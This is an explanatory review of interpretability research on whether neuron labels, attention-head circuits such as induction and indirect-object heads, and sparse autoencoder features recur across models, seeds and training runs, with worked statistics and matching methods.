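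*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* takes its title from a latent with a plausible label and an unexpected response. "Coffee" and "coffin" share their first four letters, so the latent may respond partly to spelling. It would help to test the latent on "espresso", which is related to coffee in meaning but not in spelling, and on "coffin", which is related only in spelling. A random sample of inactive passages would rarely include either word, so the label could score well in detection without anyone noticing the error.

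A component's effect can also be simpler than its inputs suggest. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that promotes the token "John" both when the prompt is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about the author of the Gospel of John. Someone who looked only at the inputs would see computer security and the Bible, and would probably call the neuron polysemantic. An automatic label for when the neuron activates does not mention John.

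Shone and Dunlap examined what neurons add to the output across many cases, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of them or fewer. This is compatible with the evidence that neurons respond to unrelated inputs, because it concerns only what they add to the output. But "polysemantic" needs the same care as any other label. The "John" neuron has at least two kinds of input and, in these examples, one effect.

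According to Chen, Huang and colleagues found that a label can score well in simulation and still miss what the neuron does in the model. A researcher who matches neurons between models by input labels alone could therefore pair two that respond to the same text but have different effects. She could also overlook a second "John" neuron in the other model if that model used it for the kings of England.

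### The cat-and-car neuron

A dispute in autumn 2026 concerned the label of one of the field's best-known neurons. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues described a neuron in InceptionV1 that responded to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". It became a standard example of polysemanticity, and Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* used it to explain to general readers why single neurons are hard to understand.

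The label mattered because it seemed to support superposition, the hypothesis behind large SAEs that a network represents more features than it has neurons. If the hypothesis is right, unrelated features that rarely occur together may share a neuron, which then responds to an arbitrary mixture such as cats and cars.

Nick Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In*, withdrew that interpretation on 15 October 2026. He now works at Goodfire, an interpretability company with a commercial interest in showing that people can understand neural networks. Goodfire was worth $1.25 billion in February, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Cammarata presents his argument as a working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay on Goodfire's site.

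Cammarata had seen the neuron's pictures hundreds of times. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter thezvi, he recalls that he had never asked what one thing they might have in common. When he did, he decided within seconds that it was a V shape. IBTimes UK reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes move its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it fires for pool tables but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

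The new label, "V shape", is clearly better than the 2020 description, "cats and cars", in one respect, because it gives a reason to expect the neuron to respond to foxes and flames. But these few examples mostly test whether the label is too narrow. "V shape" could be as much too broad as "cats and cars" was too narrow, since roofs, collars, open books and flying geese also form V shapes. Measuring the label's precision would settle this. Precision here is the share of V-shaped pictures that activate the neuron, and the pictures should include some with no animal or vehicle. A second test would check whether the neuron still responds to car fronts and cat faces when the V is covered up. The results would be more convincing if the people choosing the pictures didn't know which label they were testing.

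Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that *Zoom In* used to introduce superposition. A car feature in one layer seemed to spread into several dog neurons in the next, and he and Olah concluded that the network was storing it there for later neurons to recover. He now writes that no later neurons use that combination. Because this claim is about what the components do, it is stronger evidence against the original account than a new description of the pictures would be. He adds that this was the only such circuit he and his colleagues showed and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published another.

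He suggests recursive generalization instead of superposition, meaning that neurons grow related branches during training. One language-model neuron first responded to "iy", then to "diy", and later to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain the original letters. Another responded mainly to "pr", but also to seemingly random strings in web addresses. He could check the unifying label by decoding the strings, which turned out to contain words with "pr" in them. The "diy" neuron's history explains how its inputs became connected, but not whether they count as one meaning or two.

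Cammarata's main figures depend on that choice. In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Hindustan Times reports a separate audit of GPT-2 XL, in which he judged that about 70% of 500 randomly chosen neurons had one main meaning. In 2023, the OpenAI project that he started found only 1.7% of that model's neurons interpretable.

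The increase from 1.7% to 70% comes from a change in criterion, since both figures are for the same model. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* reports that in 2023 GPT-4 produced labels that captured more than half the variance in activation for 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons. That is 1.7%, so the lower figure probably used this criterion, which requires a correlation of at least 0.71 between predicted and real activations. Even "Arabic script", with a correlation of 0.74, would only just pass.

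The 2026 audits checked whether a neuron's activations have one main theme. A neuron might have one and still fail the 2023 test because GPT-4 wrote a poor label, because the simulator used the label badly, or because the theme doesn't determine how strongly the neuron fires. The Qwen figure is even less comparable because it comes from a much newer model and counts poles instead of neurons. Mowshowitz, who thinks the work is solid but in some ways overstated, also warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable. Sampling error matters far less, at about four percentage points either way for a result of 70% in a sample of 500 neurons.

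Cammarata acknowledges that the numbers depend on the thresholds chosen, especially how weak an activation can be and still count. One neuron responds to the *Titanic* at full strength, but at lower levels it also responds to other voyages and to steam engines. His tool also reported some unrelated uses for this neuron, but in many of these cases the next word was "boat". The tool had analyzed only the preceding text, so it did not detect what the neuron was predicting. In the sets he has examined more closely, he estimates that closer to 97% of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations are counted, though the samples are small. He considers any single score a rough guide and included one because early readers wanted it.

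Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay's definition of a neuron with one meaning is too loose. IBTimes UK reports that he found the work interesting but thought several of its examples still looked polysemantic. He also doubts that understanding part of what a neuron does guarantees a complete picture. A neuron for pointed objects could have a quite different role when it fires together with another neuron, and a list of single-neuron labels would not show this.

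The objection about looseness also applies to broad labels in general. People can usually think of a description that covers even a varied set of pictures or texts, and a vaguer description is easier to find. Cammarata replies that the exact count matters less than why things share a neuron. Superposition predicts an arbitrary grouping, while recursive generalization predicts one that follows some similarity. But a judge who already expects a similarity will find one more often, so it is hard to tell the two explanations apart by inspecting examples. Following neurons through training, as Cammarata did with "iy", is a better test if someone predicts the next branch before it appears.

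Goodfire published the promised companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, on 10 November 2026. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied a different model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. They address the dispute over what counts as one concept by grouping each neuron's activity by function. They trace which earlier components make the neuron fire and which later ones use its output, and call each distinct pattern a mode. Most neurons had a single mode or one whose effects far outweighed the others'. They accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

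Their labels come from AI agents that run experiments on the neurons, and they tested the labels in several ways. Using a label, a language model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A broad label can pass this kind of test. If the test used equal numbers of activating and random passages, and the model made mistakes only on the random ones, it would wrongly accept 10% of them. For a neuron that fires in 1% of passages, about nine in ten of the passages the model accepted would not activate it.

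The other tests are harder for a broad label to pass. In one, a model used the label to simulate a neuron's strong activations token by token. Replacing the real values with the simulated ones undid some of the damage from ablating the neuron, reaching 73% of the most that the method could restore. This test scores a label by how the simulated values affect the model, and it penalises false alarms as well as misses. In another, a model used the labels to write texts that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The labels can therefore lead to very effective inputs, but the share of written texts that failed to activate the neurons would better measure whether the labels are too broad.

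The simulation test and the claim about modes both mainly concern strong activations. Tigges and colleagues defend this focus with an ablation. When they removed the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through the model, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Most of what the neurons contribute therefore seems to come from strong activations, where the labels work best. In comparisons between models, a label of this kind supports a claim about strong activations, but two neurons that share it may still differ in their weaker ones.

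## Do named attention heads and circuits recur in other models?

Attention heads are easier to compare across models than neurons are. GPT-2 small has 144 heads and 36,864 neurons, and a short test can check whether a head fits the definition of one of the best-known types. The induction head has the strongest record of recurrence. Olsson and colleagues found heads that fit the definition in transformers of many sizes. These heads formed at about the point in training when the models abruptly got better at in-context learning, which means using earlier text to predict later text.

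Olsson and colleagues also removed the heads, because timing alone does not show that they cause the improvement. These ablations gave strong causal evidence for small attention-only transformers, but the evidence for larger models with MLPs was correlational. The 2024 work on Llama-3-8B later ablated heads in larger models. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (Sabry and Belz, 2025) reports that in this work, removing a small fraction of the highest-scoring heads cut the benefit of worked examples in the prompt by up to about 32% on abstract pattern tasks, and also reduced it on language tasks.

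### What an induction score leaves open

A high induction score shows that a head finds and copies repeated tokens, but not how much the model relies on that head for a given task. In 2025 Yin and Steinhardt studied which heads matter for few-shot learning, in which a model picks up a task from a handful of examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Their ablations indicated that few-shot performance depends mainly on the function-vector heads, especially in larger models, although researchers have often credited induction heads. Someone who correctly identifies induction heads in a new model may therefore still not have found the heads that matter most for few-shot learning.

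Sabry and Belz studied this question by training models to do more induction. They trained transformers with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on ordinary text, either alone or mixed with copying drills. The basic drill was 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. In other versions, the second 20 tokens were in reverse order, or a coin flip decided their direction. Each passage had a 50% chance of including a drill at the start of training, falling steadily to zero by the end. All models of a given size had the same training budget, so the drills replaced some ordinary text.

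The drills reliably increased induction-head activity, but few-shot performance hardly changed. On standard benchmarks, the largest model averaged 24.2 without drills and 24.3 with drills in both directions. On simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list, the largest model did best when trained only on ordinary text. The benchmark averages are weak evidence because they barely differ between models this small. Without drills, making the model nearly eight times larger raised the average only from 22.7 to 24.2.

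In a more informative ablation test, Sabry and Belz removed the top 2% of heads in each layer by induction score and compared the damage with that from removing random heads. Removing the top-scoring heads harmed in-context learning more, and the relative drop was largest in the models that had seen only ordinary text. They conclude that ordinary training concentrates this ability in a few heads, while the drills spread it over many heads that can replace one another. The models with more induction activity therefore depended less on their top-scoring heads.

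Training on backward copying had almost no effect on the score for backward-copying heads, which stayed close to undetectable at every model size. Scoring every head against a description therefore does not always turn up a match, which matters to anyone worried about template search.

### The indirect-object circuit

One of the best-known circuits in a language model performs indirect object identification, the task on which Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Wang and colleagues (2023) traced the circuit in GPT-2 small and named its heads by function. Duplicate-token heads and induction heads detect that "John" has appeared before. S-inhibition heads (S stands for the subject, "John") bring this information to the last position and steer later heads away from "John". Name-mover heads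 then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. The circuit also has backup name movers, which take over when researchers ablate the main ones, and negative name movers, which lower the name's probability.

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed this circuit in Pythia models through training and across sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues describe the result in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) as a stable algorithm whose individual components fluctuate. This supports recurrence within one model family, but the recurrence may not extend to others, since the earlier studies that Sun and Toneva relied on had found different circuits for the task in GPT-2 and Pythia.

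The circuit can also vary within a single model. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite 2026 work by Franco and colleagues, who traced a separate circuit for each prompt and found that the circuits fall into families by prompt template. The same name-mover head could carry different internal signals for different templates while keeping its general role.

Even small changes to the examples can matter. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, note that adding, removing or replacing a few equivalent examples can change the circuit that a discovery method returns. Their remedy is to rerun the method many times, dropping each example with probability p, and to keep a component only if it appears in more than a share τ of the reruns. With high statistical confidence, each such decision then survives any r edits to the set of examples, where

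r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

If each rerun drops 90% of the examples and the required share is 95%, the guarantee covers five edits. On language tasks including indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, the resulting circuits had up to 80% fewer edges (connections between components) and were at least as accurate. Researchers who use different example sets for two models could mistake this instability for a difference between the models.

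### Testing every subset of fourteen heads

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the same task without looking for named heads. It compared GPT-2 small with five models of the same architecture from Stanford's Mistral project, which differ from one another only in their seeds. GPT-2 small also had different training data and scales its attention differently, so only comparisons among the five isolate the effect of the seed.

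Their test uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the repeated name. One prompt ends "John gave a drink to" and the other "Mary gave a drink to", so the correct answers are opposite. The researchers run the model on the first prompt but replace the outputs of a chosen set of heads, at the last token, with those heads' outputs on the second prompt. The swap succeeds if the model then prefers the second prompt's answer. If μ(S) is the share of prompt pairs on which swapping the set S succeeds, then

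heads needed at threshold τ = the size of the smallest set S with μ(S) > τ

For each model, He and colleagues swapped each head individually and kept the 14 with the largest effects. They then tested all 2¹⁴ = 16,384 subsets of these heads on 2,048 prompt pairs. This selection could miss heads that matter only in combination, so they also tested all 144 heads individually and all 10,296 pairs.

| Model | Success with best single head | Best pair | Best three | Heads needed at 0.9 | Heads needed at 0.95 |
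|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 7.2% | 46.6% | 90.5% | 3 | 4 |
| Seed 21 | 42.3% | 96.3% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 49 | 37.5% | 90.7% | 99.2% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 81 | 47.7% | 97.5% | 99.9% | 2 | 2 |
| Seed 343 | 31.4% | 90.5% | 99.0% | 2 | 3 |
| Seed 777 | 29.0% | 95.6% | 99.7% | 2 | 2 |

All six models complete at least 98.9% of the prompts correctly. At a threshold of 0.9, GPT-2 small needs three heads and each of the five seeds needs two. At 0.95, GPT-2 small needs four heads and two of the seeds need three. A smaller set for GPT-2 small at 0.95 could exist outside its pool of 14 heads, but the other head counts hold for all 144 heads.

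The five seeds agree on how many heads are needed at some thresholds but not others. Across the five models, the best pair of heads succeeds on 90.5% to 97.5% of prompt pairs. All five models therefore need two heads at a threshold of 0.9 and three at 0.98, but they disagree at 0.95, which falls inside that range. The difference from GPT-2 small depends much less on the threshold, because its best pair succeeds less than half the time.

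The number of heads needed can also change within one training run. When He and colleagues tested the seed 21 model at five points in the second half of its training, its best pair of heads scored 95.8%, 93.7%, 94.4%, 94.0% and 96.3%. At a 95% threshold, the model needed two heads, then three, then two again, while its accuracy on the task never fell below 98.5%. Reporting only the number of heads makes a small change in a continuous score look like a change of mechanism.

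In each of the five seeds, exactly one pair of heads exceeds 0.9. The head numbers differ, as expected, but the depths are similar: counting layers from 0, every pair has one head in layer 8 and the other in layer 9 or 10. In GPT-2 small, the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8 and most of the name movers are in layers 9 and 10, so each pair might contain one head of each type. Depth alone can't confirm this, and GPT-2 small differs in that its smallest set consists of three S-inhibition heads and no name movers, presumably because the name movers come later and depend on the S-inhibition heads' output.

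These sets are much smaller than the full circuit because the test changes heads only at the last token. By then, other heads have detected the repeated name at earlier positions. The count therefore includes only the heads needed to redirect the answer at the last token, not all the heads involved in finding it.

The test also checks the published circuit. He and colleagues chose the 14 heads in GPT-2 small by their effects alone, and 11 of them were S-inhibition heads, name movers or backup name movers in Wang and colleagues' circuit. This supports the published list of heads, but it isn't evidence that the heads do the jobs their names describe.

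He and colleagues also tested larger models, with up to 7.6 billion parameters. They used a search to propose sets of heads, then tested those sets on new prompts. Three Qwen2.5 models recalled countries' capitals with at least 99.9% accuracy. At a threshold of 0.9, the models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters each needed three heads, while the one with 1.5 billion needed two.

Estimating such counts from a small sample is risky, because the top score among many candidate sets is partly luck. In the six smaller models, He and colleagues simulated a researcher who tests every candidate set on the same 100 prompts and accepts the best result at face value. When the best set's true success rate was half a percentage point below the threshold, the researcher wrongly concluded 38% of the time that it was above. With 2,000 prompts, the error rate was still 16%.

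### Matching heads by their attention

A comparison across seeds does not have to involve a particular task. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained 26 variants of GPT-style models from scratch, with 50 seeds for each variant that had two, four or eight layers and five seeds for each 12-layer variant. They ran the same prompts through all the models and recorded how much attention each head paid from every token to every earlier one. They compared these grids of numbers by cosine similarity, which here is 1 if two grids have the same proportions and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Then

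stability of a head = the average, over the other models, of its highest similarity to any head in the same layer

In an eight-layer model with eight heads per layer, average stability was 1.0 in the first layer and lowest in the fifth, at about 0.70. Across the models with eight or 12 layers, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through the model. Allowing heads to match heads in other layers raised the scores slightly but didn't change the overall pattern. Most of the best matches were still at a similar depth, though less consistently in the middle layers.

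A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without a null baseline, which the main analysis lacks. Heads with little in common can look similar on this measure, partly because the first token can attend only to itself. Consider a head that spreads its attention evenly over all the tokens so far and another that always attends to the first token. On a prompt of n tokens, their similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n) / n)

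The similarity between these two very different heads is 0.68 for five tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability drops sharply as prompts lengthen from five to 50 tokens, which they attribute to more varied interactions between tokens. Some of the drop may come from the measure itself, since even these two heads look less alike on longer prompts.

A baseline could also change the result for the middle layers. Bali and colleagues found that heads in those layers resemble their neighbours less than heads in early and late layers do. A head in an early layer therefore has several similar candidates to match, whether or not any of them has the same function. The greater variety of heads in the middle layers could explain some of the dip there.

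When Bali and colleagues replaced the Adam training algorithm with AdamW, which also shrinks the weights a little at each step, heads became more stable in the eight- and 12-layer models and in all the models without MLPs, but shallow models with MLPs gained little. Performance hardly changed. Layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. Both results fit the suggestion that unchecked weight growth makes separately trained models diverge. Two teams could therefore train equally good models and find different degrees of recurrence because of a training setting that neither was studying.

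Bali and colleagues also removed heads one at a time and found that the unstable ones mattered more in deeper layers, but the correlations were small and noisy. They found the residual stream more stable than the heads throughout, but they used a different measure for it, so the size of that gap has no clear meaning.

The S-inhibition heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit are 67% and 75% of the way through the network, within the range where Bali and colleagues found the least stable layers. A search for these heads' exact attention patterns in the same model trained from another seed might therefore find only rough matches, even if other heads there do the same job.

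### Different edges, same computation

To tell whether two circuits use different mechanisms, researchers need to know how much circuits vary when the mechanism stays the same. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured this within single models, using a copying task. The model sees five random words, a target word, ten other words and then the first five again, and should predict the target. Four conditions drew words from different frequency ranges, and a fifth, the control, followed natural word frequencies. For each condition, the researchers extracted three circuits from each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in all. They used ACDC, an algorithm that goes through the model's edges and removes those with little effect on the output.

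In the largest model, circuits from different conditions overlapped almost as much as circuits extracted from fresh samples of the same condition, so the differences between conditions are little evidence of specialisation. The overlap, measured as the number of edges two circuits shared divided by the number in either, averaged 37% between conditions, compared with 39% within the same condition. Depending on the condition, between 21% and 27% of the edges appeared in all three extractions. Even so, across the five models, a circuit's accuracy on test data from another sample of the same condition was between 99% and 102% of its accuracy on its own.

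Much of this performance came from edges shared across conditions. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three of the five conditions were enough to nearly match the full circuit's accuracy. Using only the edges found in all five worked much worse, retaining just 14% of the full circuit's accuracy in the largest model. When several routes can do the same job, the algorithm may keep different ones each time, in which case requiring edges to appear in all five conditions discards some that the computation needs.

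The edges found in only one condition did not perform the task on their own. When Bayat Makou and colleagues added them to the strict core, they helped the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as the condition they came from. The researchers also swapped the model's internal state at the last position between prompts from different frequency ranges. In the four larger models, the output followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, just as it did for swaps within a range. The researchers call this "phantom specialization" because the circuits look specialised but behave alike.

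A method that could not detect different mechanisms would give the same result. To rule this out, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or recalling a memorised answer, depending on the first token. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that the two rules relied on different components. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 79% and circuits for different rules by 21%. The edges specific to one rule did not help with the other. The method can therefore detect a large difference in mechanism, though it might miss subtler differences.

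A smaller study of subject–verb agreement also found circuits with different edges and similar performance. Both studies compared circuits within one model, so they do not show that separately trained models share a core. But because edges can differ even within one model, low edge overlap between two models is poor evidence of different mechanisms unless it is clearly lower than the overlap between repeated extractions from the same model.

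Bayat Makou and colleagues also found a reason to be cautious about reports of agreement. Many circuit studies keep all of a selected component's outgoing connections, even if the search selected only one. Evaluating the strict core this way raised its accuracy by 22 to 85 percentage points. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues compared whole heads in their Pythia study, so it can support the claim that similar heads take part in different models, but not that the same connections link them.

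### Whether the two kinds of search disagree

The evidence that induction heads recur comes mainly from template search. Olsson and colleagues, the 2024 work on Llama-3-8B, and Sabry and Belz all scored heads against an existing description, then ablated some of the high scorers. The evidence that the indirect-object circuit recurs in Pythia also relies on previously described head types. He and colleagues and Bali and colleagues instead made exhaustive comparisons within limits. One study was limited to sets drawn from 14 heads, and the other to matches within a layer. ACDC falls between the two approaches because it considers every edge but removes edges in sequence, without trying every combination.

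The template searches mostly report recurrence and the exhaustive comparisons report more variation, but they measure different things. A head can pass a test for copying repeated tokens in every model and still distribute its attention differently on ordinary text. When both approaches are applied to the same model, the results largely agree. Bayat Makou and colleagues found the 11 published heads in the pool for GPT-2 small. They also found that all 25 heads with the induction pattern in the largest Pythia model were in the strict core, whose edges ACDC had selected without using the names.

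The five Mistral models can be used to compare the approaches across seeds. In each model, He and colleagues found a single pair of heads that can redirect the answer, without searching for named types. Researchers could test whether these ten heads behave like S-inhibition heads or name movers. If they do, the published description correctly predicts what the heads do, even though it wasn't used to select them. Otherwise, the models do the task in different ways despite having similar accuracy and heads at similar depths.

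## Do sparse autoencoder features match across runs and models?

SAE latents, unlike attention heads, are not part of the original network. They come from training a separate SAE, which adds its own randomness. When latents from two models fail to match, either the models differ or the SAEs have decomposed similar activations in different ways. Researchers can estimate the second effect by training several SAEs on one model.

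An SAE's encoder computes the latents' strengths on an activation vector x, and its decoder holds their directions. Training adjusts both to reduce

loss = average of [ ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (total strength of the latents) ]

Here x̂ is the reconstruction of x, and λ sets the weight of the second term, an L1 penalty. Many recent SAEs replace the penalty with TopK, which keeps the k strongest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK instead fixes the average number of active latents per input over a batch. None of these rules determines a unique dictionary, and SAEs with quite different dictionaries can reconstruct the activations about equally well.

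### Matching latents and counting the matches

The simplest way to compare two latents is to measure the angle between their directions. The cosine of the angle is 1 if the directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Several studies count two latents as a match if the cosine is at least 0.7, which allows an angle of up to about 46 degrees. Random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a match at this threshold is unlikely to be chance. But the comparison makes sense only for SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model, since McCann found that even models that differ only in seed can have coordinates rotated relative to each other.

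To compare latents from different models, researchers run the same text through both models and correlate the latents' activation strengths token by token, as Bricken and colleagues did with the Arabic latent. This works for any two models that split text into the same tokens. Chance matches are a greater risk here, especially with little text. If two latents each fire only once in the sample, and on the same token, their correlation is exactly 1 even if their strengths differ.

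Either method produces a grid of similarities, and researchers then have to decide what counts as a match. The example below uses made-up numbers for two SAEs with four latents each.

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| A3 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| A4 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

Nearest-neighbour matching pairs each latent in A with the most similar latent in B. A1, A2 and A3 are all paired with B1, with similarities above the 0.7 threshold, so the match rate is 75%. Starting from B instead gives 50%. Mutual matching keeps a pair only if each latent is the other's nearest neighbour, which leaves A1 and B1 and a match rate of 25%. One-to-one matching gives every latent a different partner and maximises total similarity. It pairs A1 with B1, A2 with B2 and so on, and two of the four pairs pass the threshold,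 so the match rate is 50%.

The gap can be far larger in practice. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, trained SAEs with 1,568 latents on images of handwritten digits, using three seeds. In one setting, 48.28% of latents had a nearest neighbour with a similarity above 0.7, but only 1.74% passed a stricter test. This test matches latents one to one by decoder direction and again by encoder weights, and counts a latent only if it has the same partner in both matchings, with a similarity above 0.7.

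Much of the gap in match rates for the digit SAEs could come from the extra condition on the encoder rather than from the one-to-one rule. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) tried both nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching on SAEs for GPT-2. Of the latents matched by either method, 97.8% were matched by both.

Agreement between the two matchings is weak evidence if the test has no similarity threshold. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that one-to-one matching must give every latent a partner. The encoder and decoder matchings can therefore give a latent the same partner even when the two are only moderately similar, like A3 and B3 in the example.

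### Different seeds on the same model

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. When SAEs with 131,000 latents were trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B, about 30% of the latents were shared across seeds. Latents also differed between seeds in several layers of three language models, with two datasets and several SAE designs. TopK SAEs depended more on the seed than SAEs with an L1 penalty, even at the same level of sparsity. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activations, but that its latents are not a complete list of the features the model uses.

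The model was the same each time, so differences between models cannot explain why 70% of the features failed to match. The comparison used whole dictionaries, so choosing features with familiar labels could not have raised the 30% that matched.

The match rate also depends on how much data the SAE is trained on. Ghosh and colleagues trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK SAEs, the share of strictly matched latents rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. Two SAEs can therefore preserve a model's behaviour about equally well while sharing very few latents, and some mismatches between seeds may result from too little training.

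Jedryszek and Crook raised the match rate by penalising large SAE weights. In TopK SAEs for Pythia-70M, the fraction of active latents that were strictly shared rose from under 2% to about 35%. But most latents became inactive during training. In the setting they examined most closely, only 1,699 of 16,384 remained active, so the number of shared latents grew much less than the fraction did, from at most about 330 to about 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that a smaller dictionary trained without the penalty would learn similar latents, but they did not test this.

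Gerasimov and colleagues looked at which latents recur. They trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on one layer of GPT-2, then measured how often each latent in one SAE had a match in the other 95:

reappearance rate = (number of other SAEs with a latent at cosine 0.7 or more) ÷ 95

The average was about 75%. Most latents recurred in nearly every run, a smaller group recurred in almost none, and few fell in between. This average is much higher than Paulo and Belrose's 30%, but the studies differed in model, part of the model, dictionary size and matching rule.

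Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Removing unstable latents did much less damage to reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable latents were active on 0.18% of tokens on average and stable ones on 0.44%. This lower frequency does not explain the difference, because the larger group of unstable latents still had more activations in total.

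The labels of stable and unstable latents also differed. Automatic explanations mentioned a "substring" for 38.9% of unstable latents and 11.3% of stable ones, and a "phrase" for 4.1% of unstable latents and 32.0% of stable ones. GPT-5 predicted with 88% accuracy whether a latent was stable from its explanation alone. A researcher who picks latents with labels about meaning rather than spelling will therefore tend to pick ones that recur, and will overestimate how much of the dictionary recurs.

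Gerasimov and colleagues argue that the unstable latents in GPT-2 are more than noise, because SAEs trained with different seeds learn different directions within a subspace that recurs. For example, if some activations vary within a plane, one SAE might place latents at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and another at 60, 180 and 300. Every latent would then be 60 degrees from its nearest counterparts, a cosine of 0.5, so none of them would match, even though both sets span the same plane.

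The unstable latents occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, about 59% to 65% of those available compared with 80% to 81%. Even a random subspace with 60% of the dimensions would capture about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so the overlap between seeds has to be well above 60% to be meaningful.

In a separate, more convincing test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise unstable latents from their directions in one SAE, then applied it to an SAE trained with a different seed. Its F1 score was almost as high on the new seed, at about 0.67 to 0.73 depending on the definition of unstable. With an average reappearance rate of 75%, at most about 28% of latents can be unstable, so labelling every latent unstable would score no more than about 0.44. The unstable directions therefore lie in similar regions across seeds, even though the individual latents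 differ.

### When two latents count as the same

Two SAE latents can match by angle or by activation. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that either match can be perfect while the other is zero, even if both SAEs reconstruct the activations exactly. Suppose a model uses one direction for questions in both French and English. An SAE could give that direction to two latents, one for each language, which would point the same way but never fire together. Conversely, if a model always activates two perpendicular directions together, latents for these directions would fire on the same inputs at proportional strengths but have a cosine of zero.

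Suvorikova and colleagues also consider causal similarity, which compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed. If the rest of the model responds linearly and in the same way on every input, then

causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine between the two latents' effects on the output

An activation similarity of 0.8 multiplied by a cosine of 0.5 between the effects gives a causal similarity of 0.4. Two latents that fire on different inputs cannot have similar effects by this measure. Latents that fire together can still have very different effects, which correlation alone would not reveal. The formula is only approximate in real models because later layers are not linear.

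Matching individual latents also fails when one SAE splits a feature among several latents. If four latents in one SAE divide the activity of a single latent in another equally and without overlap, the single latent's activation similarity to each is √(1/4) = 0.5. All four fall below a threshold of 0.7, although together they reproduce the single latent's activity exactly. If all four also had the same direction as the single latent, matching by angle would count four matches.

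To allow for this, Suvorikova and colleagues use a method called optimal transport. They weight each latent by its average squared strength, then redistribute the weights of one dictionary over the other with the least total mismatch. Moving weight between similar latents adds little mismatch, so a latent can send a quarter of its weight to each of its four parts. The total mismatch measures how much the dictionaries differ, and each latent's contribution shows where they differ. In tests on SAEs with different seeds in four language models, weakly active latents accounted for a substantial part of the mismatch in larger dictionaries. That fits the finding that unstable latents contribute little to GPT-2's predictions.

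Weighting by strength makes rare latents count less in the measure, though they may be the ones a safety researcher wants to find. The result also depends on which texts the researcher uses, because the weights and similarities are both computed from them.

### A transformer and a model without attention

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Universality*, matched latents between Pythia-160M, a transformer, and Mamba-130M, which has no attention heads and instead carries information forward in a state it updates at each token. They trained an SAE with 24,576 latents on every layer of both models and ran a million tokens through them. They then took each Pythia latent's highest correlation with any latent in any Mamba layer.

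A single average correlation would be hard to interpret, so Wang and colleagues added three comparisons.

| Pythia latents compared with | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| SAEs with another seed on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random SAEs of the same size and sparsity | below 0.196 in 99% of cases |

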